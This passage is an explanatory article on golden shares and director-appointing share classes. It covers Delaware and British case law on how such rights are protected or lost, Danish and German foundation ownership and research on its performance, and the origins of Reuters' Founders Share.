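# Golden shares and special share classes that carry the right to appoint directors

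## How a share can carry board seats, and how the right can be lost

A golden share is a share, usually a single one with little or no economic value, that gives its holder special rights to override or block a company's ordinary shareholders. Some companies go further and give one holder a class of shares with the right to appoint directors, however little money the holder has put in. The holder is typically a trust, a foundation, another company or a government, and its role is to protect something other than investors' returns, such as a newspaper's independence or a state's interest in its defence industry. Here, "mission body" means any such holder.

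The device is old. Nineteenth-century industrialists left controlling shares to foundations, the British government kept golden shares in companies it privatised in the 1980s, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a special class of stock that elects directors. Whether such a right lasts depends mostly on ordinary company law, which for the American cases usually means the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate.

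### Directors, votes and money

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute (*Directors and Officers*), a company's board of directors manages its business or directs the people who do. In practice, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves large deals, issues new shares and decides whether to propose a merger. Executives do the daily work but answer to the board, so whoever picks a majority of the directors has final say over most of what the company does.

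Shareholders normally elect the directors. Under the default rules in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, elections are annual, each share carries one vote, and the candidates with the most votes win. A holder of 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat, unless the company has adopted cumulative voting, which lets a minority concentrate its votes on one candidate.

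The charter, the company's constitution, can override much of this. Delaware lawyers call it the certificate of incorporation, and British lawyers call it the articles of association. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a charter create classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, and it does not tie those rights to dividends.

In *Lehrman v. Cohen* (1966), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a share that carried the right to elect a director but almost no economic interest. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, held equal voting stakes in the grocer Giant Food, and each elected two of its four directors. To break ties, they amended the charter in 1949 to create a third class, consisting of one share with a par value of $10, whose holder elected a fifth director. The share went to the company's lawyer, Joseph Danzansky. It earned no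 dividends and would return only $10 in a liquidation. Jacob Lehrman later sued, arguing that the share was a disguised voting trust, an arrangement in which shareholders hand their votes to a trustee and which Delaware then limited to ten years. Justice Herrmann disagreed, reasoning that the families still voted their own stock as they pleased and that the new share had become part of the company's capital. He held that its trivial price was "of no legal significance". On his reading, section 151(a) permits stock with votes and no economic interest, as well as stock with an economic interest and no votes. A trust or foundation that elects directors with a nearly worthless Delaware share relies on the same reading.

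### A class with its own seats

Under section 141(d), a charter may give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and may set those directors' terms of office and voting power. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director without cause, but if a class elected the director, only that class can do so. This protection does not extend to removal for cause. If one of the class's seats becomes vacant, its remaining directors fill it unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, under section 223, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

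A mission body would want board seats and not merely votes, because issuing new shares can dilute its votes. Suppose a foundation holds 51 of a company's 100 votes, and the company issues 50 new shares to other investors. The foundation now has 51 of 150 votes, or 34%, and has lost control without selling any shares. To keep a bare majority, it would have had to buy 25 of the new shares and spend similar sums in every later round. This dilution will happen repeatedly if the company needs a lot of capital.

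If the charter instead gives the foundation a class of stock that elects four of seven directors, the foundation still elects four whether the company issues 50 new shares or 50 million. But if the board grows to nine and ordinary shareholders fill the two new seats, the foundation loses its majority. The charter can prevent this by promising the class "a majority of the directors", so that it gains a fifth seat when the board expands to nine. It can also give the class's directors extra votes, as section 141(d) allows. With two votes each, four directors would cast eight of the thirteen votes on a nine-seat board, but on a twelve-seat board the other eight directors could tie them 8–8.

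The remaining danger is that investors amend the charter to remove the foundation's seats. Under section 242(b)(1), in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* provisions, the board proposes an amendment and a majority of the outstanding voting stock approves it. Investors cannot remove the seats with that majority alone, because section 242(b)(2) also requires a separate vote of the affected class. The class gets this vote on any amendment that would alter the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares to its disadvantage, even if the charter grants it no vote. A trust that holds all the shares of a class can therefore veto such an amendment. If the class also elects most of the board, its directors can block the amendment earlier by not proposing it.

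### The British rule

British law is much the same. Under section 630 of the *Companies Act 2006*, a company may vary the rights of a class only as its articles provide or, if they have no such provision, with the consent of the class. Consent requires written agreement from holders of three-quarters of the class by nominal value, or a special resolution at a separate meeting of the class. Abolishing a right or changing the clause that governs variation also counts as a variation, so a company cannot avoid these requirements by changing that clause first. Dissenters with at least 15% of the class have 21 days to ask a court to cancel the change as unfairly prejudicial. This remedy helps minorities within a class, but not a body that holds its only share.

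The articles can also weaken the protection. The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* give the example of a company whose articles require the consent of only 51% of the class. Articles may instead set a stricter requirement, or entrench the right so that section 630 cannot be used to override it. The Act does not affect the courts' other powers, including the power to approve a scheme of arrangement, a court-supervised reorganisation of the company.

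The leading case on what counts as a class right concerns a right to appoint a director. Cumbrian Newspapers held 10.67% of the company that published the *Cumberland and Westmorland Herald*. As part of a deal between the two businesses, the publisher's articles gave Cumbrian several rights, including the right to appoint a director for as long as it held at least a tenth of the shares. The articles gave these rights to Cumbrian by name and did not attach them to any particular shares. The publisher's board later wanted to cancel them by a special resolution of all the shareholders. Mr Justice Scott (1986), in *Cumbrian Newspapers Group Ltd. v. Cumberland & Westmorland Herald*, held that they were nevertheless class rights, because Cumbrian enjoyed them as a shareholder, and that the publisher could not remove them without Cumbrian's consent.

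An issue of new shares equal to about 7% of the existing total would have taken Cumbrian below the 10% threshold and ended its right to a director without any vote on the right itself. Cumbrian could defend its position because the articles also gave it first call on unissued shares, but it would have had to pay for new shares each time.

Removal of directors is harder to control in Britain than in Delaware. By statute, shareholders can remove any director by ordinary resolution. The House of Lords allowed a way round this in *Bushell v Faith* (1970), where the articles tripled the votes on a director's shares on any resolution to remove that director. According to legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*, the reasoning was that Parliament had made an ordinary resolution sufficient but had never restricted the votes a company may attach to a share. A British mission body that wants to protect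 its directors from removal needs a clause of this kind as well as a right to appoint them.

### Appointing, blocking, and the duties of directors

A blocking right lets its holder stop a specified act, such as a takeover or a change to the charter, but not choose who sits on the board. The Reuters share, which protects editorial independence, mainly carries a blocking right, while Anthropic's Class T stock carries an appointment right, which lets a trust elect directors. A charter can grant both rights.

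The holder of a blocking right does not need sympathetic directors or long attention to the business, and only has to refuse at the right moment. But the right covers only the acts on its list, so a board may underfund a newsroom or drop a research programme without ever doing anything the holder can veto. A right to appoint directors gives the holder influence over those daily decisions, but the directors may come to disagree with the body that chose them.

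Directors appointed through a special share owe duties to the company and all its stockholders. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors must seek to maximise the company's long-term value for stockholders and may consider other groups only as a means to that end (cases summarised in Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). When control of the company is for sale, the *Revlon* decision of 1986 narrows the duty to getting the best price reasonably available. Even if a charity elects the whole board of such a company, the directors still have a legal duty to work for the investors.

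That duty is looser in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the directors of such a company to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, issued its first written decision on how this requirement applies when control changes hands. MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued under *Revlon*. The court held, as Greco and Guarnera report, that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to pursue only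 the highest price, and it dismissed the claim because an informed and disinterested committee had approved the deal.

The form lets directors put a mission ahead of price but does very little to make them do so. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. Stockholders can sue over the balancing only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. A mission body with one token share would normally fall short of both thresholds, so it has to influence the balancing by choosing the directors who do it.

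The strength of the right also depends on where it is written. A right in the charter belongs to the shares, binds every later investor and is protected by the class vote under Section 242(b)(2). A right in a contract, such as a stockholders' agreement, binds only the people who signed it and lacks that protection. A company that no longer wants to keep the promise may prefer to break it and argue about damages. Investors still like contracts because they are easier to negotiate and can include more detail.

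### Eight ways to lose it

Enlarging the board dilutes a class's right to appoint directors, and this is the easiest failure to overlook. Under section 141(b), the bylaws, a company's secondary rulebook, set the number of directors unless the charter does. Stockholders can amend the bylaws without changing the charter, so even a class that elects most of the board cannot be sure of preventing an enlargement. In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, the charter gave three directors to investors who had taken roughly 30% of the equity in 2007, but only the bylaws fixed the board at seven. A bylaw amendment could therefore have enlarged the board and left the investors with less than three sevenths of the seats.

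Putting the number in the charter helps, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the class vote protects a class's special rights and Delaware's courts read that phrase narrowly. In *Dickey Clay*, a 1942 case, a company increased its authorised class A stock, which ranked ahead of the common stock for dividends. Most of the common stock voted against the increase, but the court refused it a separate vote because only its "relative position" had worsened, and its own rights were unchanged. Chief Justice Seitz (2024) followed that reasoning in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, where holders of non-voting stock sought a separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. A court could apply the same reasoning to a charter amendment that adds two directors, since the class would still elect four, even though four seats carry less weight on a larger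 board. That argument would not be available if the class had been expressly promised a majority.

The rule on amendment also has gaps. Chancellor Allen (1989), in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-Craft Industries*, repeated the principle that a charter must express special rights clearly and that courts will not presume them, so a right that was understood but not written down gets no class vote. A charter may also let stockholders as a whole increase the authorised shares of a class. The board could then issue enough of the special stock to a friendlier holder to outvote the original holder within the class.

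Mergers are the more serious gap, as *Warner* showed. Time was buying Warner Communications in two steps, first about half the common stock for cash, then a merger. Chris-Craft's subsidiary BHC held Warner preferred stock, and Warner could not "amend, alter or repeal" any charter provision to that stock's disadvantage unless holders of two-thirds of it agreed. The merger would convert the stock into a new Time security, and both sides accepted for the purposes of argument that this would hurt BHC. Allen still found no right to vote, because the harm came from the conversion and not from the routine charter change that followed. The conversion took place under section 251, the merger statute, which requires no class vote.

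Taken alone, the decision would let a company escape almost any class right by merging with an empty shell. Avatex tried something similar in 1998, when it planned to merge into its own new subsidiary, Xetava, whose charter had no preferred stock, and then rename the subsidiary Avatex. Preferred holders would end up with about 73% of the common stock and none of their old privileges. However, their charter required a two-thirds class vote for any harmful amendment, alteration or repeal "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp*, Chief Justice Veasey (1998) held that those words entitled them to a vote, because a merger that left the old charter without effect had repealed it. He did not overrule *Warner*, and he set out the choices for future drafters. A clause that mentions only amendment gives no vote on a merger. Adding the Avatex phrase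 gives a vote on mergers that destroy the right, and a clause covering every merger gives a vote on any merger.

Lawyers have kept finding new versions of the manoeuvre, such as moving a company to another state by "conversion". In 2024 a stockholder of the advertising company The Trade Desk argued in the Delaware courts that such a move would repeal the company's charter and so needed the supermajority that the charter required for certain amendments. The company relied on the line of cases that includes *Warner*, and won. A class that elects most of the directors has some protection against these manoeuvres because a merger needs the board's approval, but a class that elects only a minority has to rely on the wording of its clause.

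An override is a procedure that lets others amend or end the right without the holder's consent, and it is usually in the original charter. Section 151(a) allows the rights of a class to depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", provided the charter clearly sets out how those facts affect the rights. A charter can therefore let a large enough majority of investors end a trust's right to appoint directors. At Giant Food, four of the five directors could redeem Danzansky's share for $10, so at least one director from each family had to agree. The security of the right depends on the size of the required majority and who can reach it. If founders and early investors together hold enough votes, they can end the right whenever they choose.

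A sunset clause works through the same section, but it ends the right automatically on a set date or event, such as a sale of shares or a fall in the holder's stake. Cumbrian's right to a director, for example, would have ended if its stake had fallen below 10%.

Waiver means that the holder gives up the right, perhaps in return for money or under pressure during a financing. Sometimes the charter lets another investor waive it. The venture capital firm Benchmark sued to stop a merger that, according to Business Law Today, would turn its preferred stock in a company called Juniper into a weaker series. Benchmark faced an argument that another investor, CIBC, could waive all the preferred holders' protections, a power the Delaware opinion calls the "Series C Trump". The court refused to stop the merger.

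A court ruling can also end a right, and rights held by contract have been more exposed to this than rights in the charter. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down much of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and its founder. He held that it gave the founder so much control over the board's decisions that it broke section 141(a), under which only the statute or the charter can take management away from the board. That year he applied the same reasoning to a contract that investors in the software company N-able had arranged before its flotation, and held that governance terms outside the charter were invalid where they took away a significant part of the board's authority. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision on 20 January 2026. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and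 Goudiss, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that the terms were voidable rather than void, because a charter could lawfully have contained them, and that a plaintiff who waited nine years had sued too late. The court did not decide whether the terms were valid. The legislature had already amended section 122 to authorise such agreements, but the amendment did not apply to the Moelis lawsuit. Contract rights are safer in Delaware than they looked in 2024, but rights in the charter are still more secure.

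Finally, the holder may leave the right unused or use it for something else. Delaware law does not require a class to fill its seats. A sitting director stays until a successor takes office, and under section 211(c) a failure to elect enough directors does not invalidate the company's acts, so a company can operate for years with a mission body's seat empty. Danzansky used his share to elect himself to the Giant Food board in 1950, and for fourteen years he had no tie to break. On 1 October 1964 the stockholders' meeting approved a fifteen-year employment contract for him at $67,600 a year. The Cohens and Danzansky voted their shares in favour, and the Lehrmans voted against. The same day the board made him president by three votes to two.

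## Foundations that hold a company's controlling votes, from 1889

Founders in northern Europe have long protected their companies by leaving most of the votes to an industrial foundation, which controls a business but has no owners. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, and in 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe created the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, which owns the optics company Zeiss. Such foundations seldom need a special right to appoint directors, because they have enough votes to elect directors as any majority shareholder would.

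The founder gives the foundation the company's shares, or at least most of the votes, and cannot take them back. Thomsen and Rose (2004) explain in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* that the foundation has no members or shareholders and can exist indefinitely if it stays solvent. Its statutes set its purpose, which is often to act in the company's best interest and give spare income to charity. They may also require it to keep a majority. Board members often choose their own successors.

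The foundation's board votes the shares at the company's general meeting and so elects the company's directors. Some founders gave control to a foundation because they had no suitable heirs, and tax encouraged others. Thomsen (2026), in *Hvad viser forskningen om den danske fondsmodel som ejerform*, a Danish review of the research, notes that industrial foundations are more common in countries such as Denmark and Sweden, which used to tax private wealth heavily. Many of the large Danish foundations are older than those taxes, however. American law, by contrast, imposes heavy penalties on foundations with a controlling interest of 20% or more in a business, according to Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*.

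### Full ownership: Zeiss

The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung holds all the capital and votes in Carl Zeiss AG and the glassmaker SCHOTT AG. It became sole owner of Zeiss in 1891 and of Schott in 1919, when, by its own account, Otto Schott transferred his shares to it. It lost its factories in eastern Germany to expropriation in 1948, re-established itself in the west, and brought much of the eastern business back after reunification. The two businesses have been stock companies only since a reform in 2003 and 2004.

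The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) published its current statutes in August of that year. They divide the owner's power between two bodies, one of which is a three-member Shareholder Council. The ministers responsible for universities in the states of Baden-Württemberg and Thuringia appoint the council, and a business-backed science funder and the national association of chambers of commerce each propose one member. The council votes the shares, so it elects the shareholders' representatives on each company's supervisory board, which in Germany appoints and dismisses the executives. The council's chair must sit on both supervisory boards and should chair them, while the other two members may not join either. Michael Bolle chairs both, according to the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung's *Foundation Administration*.

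Even a sole owner does not fill every seat on the supervisory board of a large German company. Draheim and Franke (2017) note that German law reserves a third of the seats for employees' representatives in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in those with more than 2,000. Where employees' representatives hold half the seats, the chair has a second vote to break ties, which makes the choice of chair important to the owner.

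The statutes forbid the foundation to sell its shares or let other investors in. While the foundation exists, exceptions are allowed only if a company's survival is threatened and both ministers and all three council members agree. This normally prevents dilution, but it also keeps the companies from raising equity from outsiders. The foundation also cannot borrow or give guarantees on their behalf.

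### High-vote shares: Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk

Danish foundations have often kept control of companies listed on a stock exchange by dividing the stock into A shares with many votes, which the foundation holds, and B shares with few votes, which the public buys.

The Carlsberg Foundation held 29.63% of the brewer's capital and 77.25% of its votes at the end of 2024, according to the foundation's *Asset management & investments*. With that majority, it does not need to nominate the directors itself. Carlsberg's *Annual General Meeting* (2026) shows that the supervisory board proposed the candidates for its own seats at the meeting on 16 March 2026, but none could have won against the foundation's votes.

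The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through an investment company it owns, Novo Holdings, which holds all of Novo Nordisk's A shares. Each A share carries ten times as many votes as a B share. In November 2024, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*, the A shares made up 24.07% of the capital and carried 76.02% of the votes. Novo Holdings also owned some B shares, which brought its total to 28.05% of the capital and 77.28% of the votes. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* gives almost the same totals, 28.1% and 77.3%. In 2025 the foundation used this majority to replace most of Novo Nordisk's board.

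The foundation's articles bar it from selling the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. Its aims under the articles are to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research and to support scientific and humanitarian causes. The duty to keep control therefore comes from the foundation's own rules, not the company's charter, and its strength depends on who can change those rules. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, later had its minimum ownership rule relaxed.

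### Money in one body, votes in another: Bosch

The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, holds 94% of the capital of the engineering group Robert Bosch GmbH and receives most of the profits. It has transferred its voting rights to a trust company, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, which has most of the votes. Bosch says the trust company's task is to safeguard the group's long-term existence and in particular its financial independence.

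Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) reported that in December 2020 the founder's family arranged to give almost all of its 7.4% stake to two non-profit bodies. The family kept 0.001% of the capital, with about 7% of the votes, so the trust company has about 93%. Like the lawyer's $10 share at Giant Food, the family's remaining stake carries far more voting power than its share of the capital would suggest.

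Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains the split by the foundation's charitable status, which keeps it out of business activity. The split also removes the temptation to press for larger dividends to fund grants, because the trust company, which holds the votes, makes no grants. But the charity cannot use votes to object if poor management shrinks its income.

### How long high votes last

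High-vote shares slow dilution but do not stop it. Suppose a company has 100 shares. A foundation holds 25 A shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 75 B shares with one vote each. The foundation has 250 of the 325 votes, or 77%, with a quarter of the capital. If the company sells 50 new B shares to the public, the foundation's portion of the votes falls to 67%. After 100 new shares it is 59%, and after 175 it is 50%, which is no longer a majority. With 51 ordinary shares out of 100, the foundation would lose its majority after only two new shares.

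If the A shares make up a fraction *a* of all shares and each carries *k* votes to a B share's one, they hold *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*) of the votes. This equals one half when *a* is 1 / (*k* + 1). With ten votes each, the A shares therefore keep a majority as long as they make up more than one eleventh, or about 9.1%, of all shares.

Novo Nordisk is far from that limit. On the November 2024 figures, it could issue about 173 new B shares for every 100 existing shares of both classes before Novo Holdings fell to half the votes, assuming Novo Holdings bought none of them. Novo Holdings' share of the votes has risen from about 75% at the end of 2017, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, because Novo Nordisk bought back and cancelled B shares.

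By contrast, the foundation's share of the votes fell at its other listed company, the enzyme maker Novozymes. At the end of 2017, Novo Holdings had about 25% of Novozymes' capital and 71% of its votes. In 2024 Novozymes merged with the ingredients company Chr. Hansen to form Novonesis, and paid Chr. Hansen's shareholders in new B shares. Novo Holdings was one of those shareholders, so its share of the capital hardly changed, but its share of the votes had fallen to 63.4% by the end of 2024, according to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Apply for grants*. These figures imply that the A shares are now about 11.5% of the capital, not far above the one-eleventh limit. If Novonesis issued about 55 more B shares for every 100 existing shares and Novo Holdings bought none of them, Novo Holdings would have half the votes.

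A charter right to elect a majority of the directors, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, has no such limit. But high-vote shares have the advantage that their votes also count on mergers and every other question put to shareholders.

A foundation at risk of losing voting control can buy more shares, if it has the money, or vote against issuing new ones. Thomsen calls limited access to equity the model's most important weakness, because foundations that want to keep control are reluctant to let their companies issue many new shares. The company may then grow more slowly or borrow more.

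### Profits and growth

Economists had reasons to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly. Nobody on the foundation's board gains personally when the company earns more, and no outsider can take over the company and replace poor managers. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that non-profit control would therefore rarely survive in ordinary business.

In two studies, Danish companies controlled by foundations performed at least as well as the companies they were compared with. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen 1996) used the accounts of Denmark's 300 largest companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned companies did slightly better than those with personal or dispersed owners. Because managers can influence accounts, Thomsen and Rose added stock market measures. They compared 20 companies in which foundations had majority control with the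 other 151 that stayed listed in Copenhagen from 1996 to 1999. The 20 did at least as well on risk-adjusted share returns, accounting returns and Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

Twenty companies over four years is a small sample, and Thomsen and Rose included only companies that stayed listed throughout. Leaving out failed companies makes whichever group had more failures look better than it was. Leaving out acquired companies probably made the comparison group's returns look lower than they were, because buyers usually pay a premium and foundation control prevents takeovers.

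*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) used a much wider sample of 296 listed companies, with data from 2001 to 2020. In 97 of them, a foundation was the largest owner and had at least 20% of the votes. The comparison group was family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Foundation-owned companies averaged a return on assets, before interest, tax and depreciation, of 12.1%, against 10.0% for the others. Their average Tobin's q was 1.63, against 1.32. After adjustments for size, debt, age and other differences, the gap was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points in return on assets and about 0.5 in Tobin's q.

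Among foundation-owned companies, listed ones had a return on assets about 3.4 percentage points lower than similar unlisted ones, and invested less. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that pressure from outside shareholders weakens the foundation's commitment to the long term.

The findings on growth are less favourable. A 2023 study by Block and Fathollahi, cited in Thomsen's review, found that sales at companies in Germany, Austria and Switzerland grew more slowly under foundation ownership, but employment did not. They attribute this to foundations' cautious strategy of avoiding large acquisitions and debt-financed expansion. Danish data fit that explanation. Thomsen and colleagues found that equity made up 52% of the assets of foundation-owned companies, compared with 42% at other companies. The gap was 11 percentage points after adjustments, and 6 when they compared foundation-owned companies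 only with family firms.

### Survival and turnover of managers

The same study by Thomsen and colleagues is the main source on how long foundation-owned companies survive. It followed 394 of them in Denmark from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with about 50,000 other limited companies in any given year, of which roughly 40% were family firms. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies last more than 40 years, compared with 10% of the others.

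Much of that gap could arise because founders typically hand over a company about 30 years after starting it, so a company that fails at ten never has the chance to become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge this and look separately at companies that had reached 30. By age 60, 30% of the foundation-owned companies had disappeared, against 80% of the rest. This comparison is better evidence, but it does not adjust for size, and the foundation-owned companies were far larger, with 817 employees on average against 38. In another test, which adjusted for size and profits, foundation-owned companies were less likely to close or merge than companies in general, but the difference from family firms was not statistically significant.

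After adjusting for the number of managers and other differences between companies, the study found that foundation-owned companies lost about 0.07 fewer senior managers a year than companies generally, and 0.03 fewer than family firms, a result that was only weakly significant. Before adjustment, foundation-owned companies lost more senior managers, an average of 0.13 a year compared with 0.07 at other companies, but they also had more managers to lose.

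After a year of losses, managers' departures rose more sharply in foundation-owned companies than in others, enough to cancel out their usually lower turnover. The difference was even larger when compared with family firms, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss their own members. Among large companies, the extra increase was not statistically significant. The data do not separate dismissals from resignations, but they give little support to the idea that foundations leave failing managers in place.

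### What selection leaves unproved

None of these studies was a randomized experiment. Founders choose whether to create a foundation, and a founder with a failing company has little to give. Companies that end up with foundations may already have been profitable and cautious, in which case the foundation would be a result of their success and not its cause. Thomsen and colleagues say such selection is very likely and do not recommend forcing other companies to adopt the model.

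Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and that few founders could have predicted profits that far ahead. They also argue that competition should have worn away an advantage that came only from a good start, and they see no sustained decline. These replies address founders' foresight better than survivorship, because a sample of foundations that still had control would leave out any that sold out or whose company collapsed decades ago.

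They also test for a causal effect in other ways. Around the 2008 financial crisis, Tobin's q held up better in foundation-owned companies than in matched ones, by 0.38. The foundation-owned companies also seem to have cut fewer jobs, though that result is statistically weak. Following the same companies over time, they find that return on assets was higher when the foundation held a larger stake. The causation could run the other way, because a profitable company can buy back shares and so increase the foundation's percentage.

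The research also comes from a small circle with ties to its subject. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School wrote or co-wrote all the studies described so far except Block and Fathollahi's. A correction to the 2018 study (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019, *Corrigendum*) added that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped to fund the study. Schröder and Thomsen thank the Carlsberg Foundation among others for financial support, and Thomsen wrote the 2026 review for that foundation's 150th anniversary. The findings may still be right, but more replication by outsiders would help. Thomsen calls the German results more mixed, though he sees no strong evidence of worse performance there, and he advises some caution because the whole literature is small.

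### Purpose or incumbents

Critics object to industrial foundations for reasons besides their effect on profits. Thomsen and Rose describe a long German legal debate in which opponents contrast the "dead hand" of the founder with the invisible hand of the market. On this view, the foundation ties up capital for a purpose that may be outdated and protects whoever runs the company. A board that picks its own successors is not accountable to anyone with a financial reason to object.

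Defenders of foundation ownership attribute its benefits to the foundation having no owners. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that customers who cannot judge quality have reason to trust a non-profit seller, because nobody there personally profits from cheating them. Later writers extended the argument to employees and lenders, who may more readily accept an unwritten promise from an owner that will not sell. Schröder and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies had a larger advantage in health and life sciences, where buyers find quality hard to judge, which gives Hansmann's argument some support.

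Schröder and Thomsen found that investors reacted more favourably to acquisitions announced by foundation-owned companies than to those announced by other companies. If foundations mainly protected incumbent managers, their companies should make wasteful acquisitions, since managers like to run bigger firms. Together with the departures after losses, the finding is evidence against the critics' prediction for the average company, though it cannot rule out entrenchment in a particular one.

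The foundation board's distance from the company's managers seems to affect performance. Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) studied successful companies under the complete control of self-appointing boards. An earlier working paper from the same project, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared foundation-owned companies and found that they performed better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the managers. Its explanation is that distance makes board members act as "virtual owners", who see the company much as profit-seeking investors would. A foundation can keep this distance and still be involved in the business. According to Thomsen's review, the 2021 article links higher profitability to foundations that take seats on the company's board. Zeiss combines distance with involvement by putting one council member on both supervisory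 boards and keeping the others off, although the ministers must hear its executives before appointing or dismissing a council member.

Good profits do not prove that a foundation has protected its purpose, because a company can prosper while ignoring it. Some other studies come closer to the question:

- **Environmental and social conduct.** *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025), also by Schröder and Thomsen, compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size and industry from 2003 to 2020. It found higher environmental and social ratings, which held up through the financial crisis. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the advantage in the overall rating at 7.7 to 8.3 points across 28 countries.
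- **Employees.** Thomsen's review reports a 2026 study of Denmark's 2002 parental leave reform, after which leave rose by 1.3 to 2 weeks more in foundation-owned companies than in comparable family firms.
- **Lenders.** CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) describes a study of 411 listed companies from 2003 to 2021. It found better credit ratings and lower credit risk under foundation ownership, according to Thomsen's review.

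These results suggest that foundation-owned companies treat people other than shareholders somewhat better. But general ratings cannot show whether a foundation has followed its founder's instructions, and lenders may simply prefer cautious borrowers.

The dispute is hard to settle partly because many founders made the company's survival part of the foundation's purpose. The first aim in the Zeiss statutes is to support precision engineering by continuing to run the two companies, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for its own companies. A board that keeps such a company independent serves both the founder's purpose and the managers' interests, and an outsider cannot easily tell which the board put first. Other clauses are easier to check, such as the Zeiss statutes' limit of eight hours on the normal working day unless a collective agreement lawfully provides otherwise.

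A foundation has no shareholders above it to enforce those clauses, so someone else must. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a generally favourable review, warns that the model needs a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted". Denmark has a special statute for industrial foundations and a public authority that supervises them. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a proposed model law that would require at least three board members, so that they can check one another, and disclosure of the foundation's dealings with people connected to it. The law would let each country choose its own form of supervision.

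## Reuters and The Economist: shares that protect editorial independence, 1941 to 2026

An industrial foundation protects a company by holding most of its votes, so it needs a founder willing to give them away. The news agency Reuters had no such founder when it sold shares to the public in 1984. The newspapers that owned it stood to profit from the sale, and they protected its independence with a single £1 share. At The Economist, a weekly newspaper based in London, holders of two classes of shares elect the directors, and a group of trustees holds vetoes.

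### From a contract among newspapers to a share

Reuters adopted its Trust Principles in 1941 by agreement with its two shareholders, the Press Association and the Newspaper Proprietors Association, which both represented British newspapers. According to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*, the principles required Reuters and its employees to act with integrity and without bias. In 1953 the two associations signed an Agreement of Trust with the Australian and New Zealand press associations. Reuters Group's *Form 6-K* (2008), a filing with the American securities regulator, records that these four then held all of Reuters' stock and agreed to follow the principles as shareholders.

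The 1953 agreement was a contract, so it would not bind investors who bought Reuters shares on the stock exchange. For the flotation, the owners therefore formed Reuters Founders Share Company Limited to hold one Founders Share in Reuters, and wrote the share's powers into Reuters' articles. In a Deed of Mutual Covenant dated 9 May 1984, the newspaper bodies also renewed their promises to each other.

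Reuters Founders Share Company's *Memorandum of Association* (1997) sets out five principles that the company must use its rights to secure:

- Reuters must never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction".
- It must preserve its integrity, independence and freedom from bias.
- It must supply unbiased and reliable news to the media and its other customers.
- It must pay due regard to the interests it serves besides the media.
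- It must spare no effort to develop its services and keep its leading position in news and information.

Under the memorandum, the Founders Share Company judges for itself whether Reuters is complying. This gave the company's directors a good deal of freedom when the principles on ownership and growth conflicted in 2007.

### The original powers

The articles that Reuters Group (1997) adopted show how the Founders Share worked before the Thomson takeover. Reuters was putting a new holding company at the top of the group and copied the share's existing terms into that company's articles.

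Under these articles, nobody could keep 15% or more of any class of Reuters' ordinary capital. If someone reached that level, the directors had to serve a notice that suspended the votes on all of that person's shares. The holder then had 21 days, or longer if the directors agreed, to sell enough shares to fall below 15%. If the holder refused, the directors had to sell the shares as far as they could. The few exceptions included a year's grace for a bank that had underwritten a share issue and could not place the shares.

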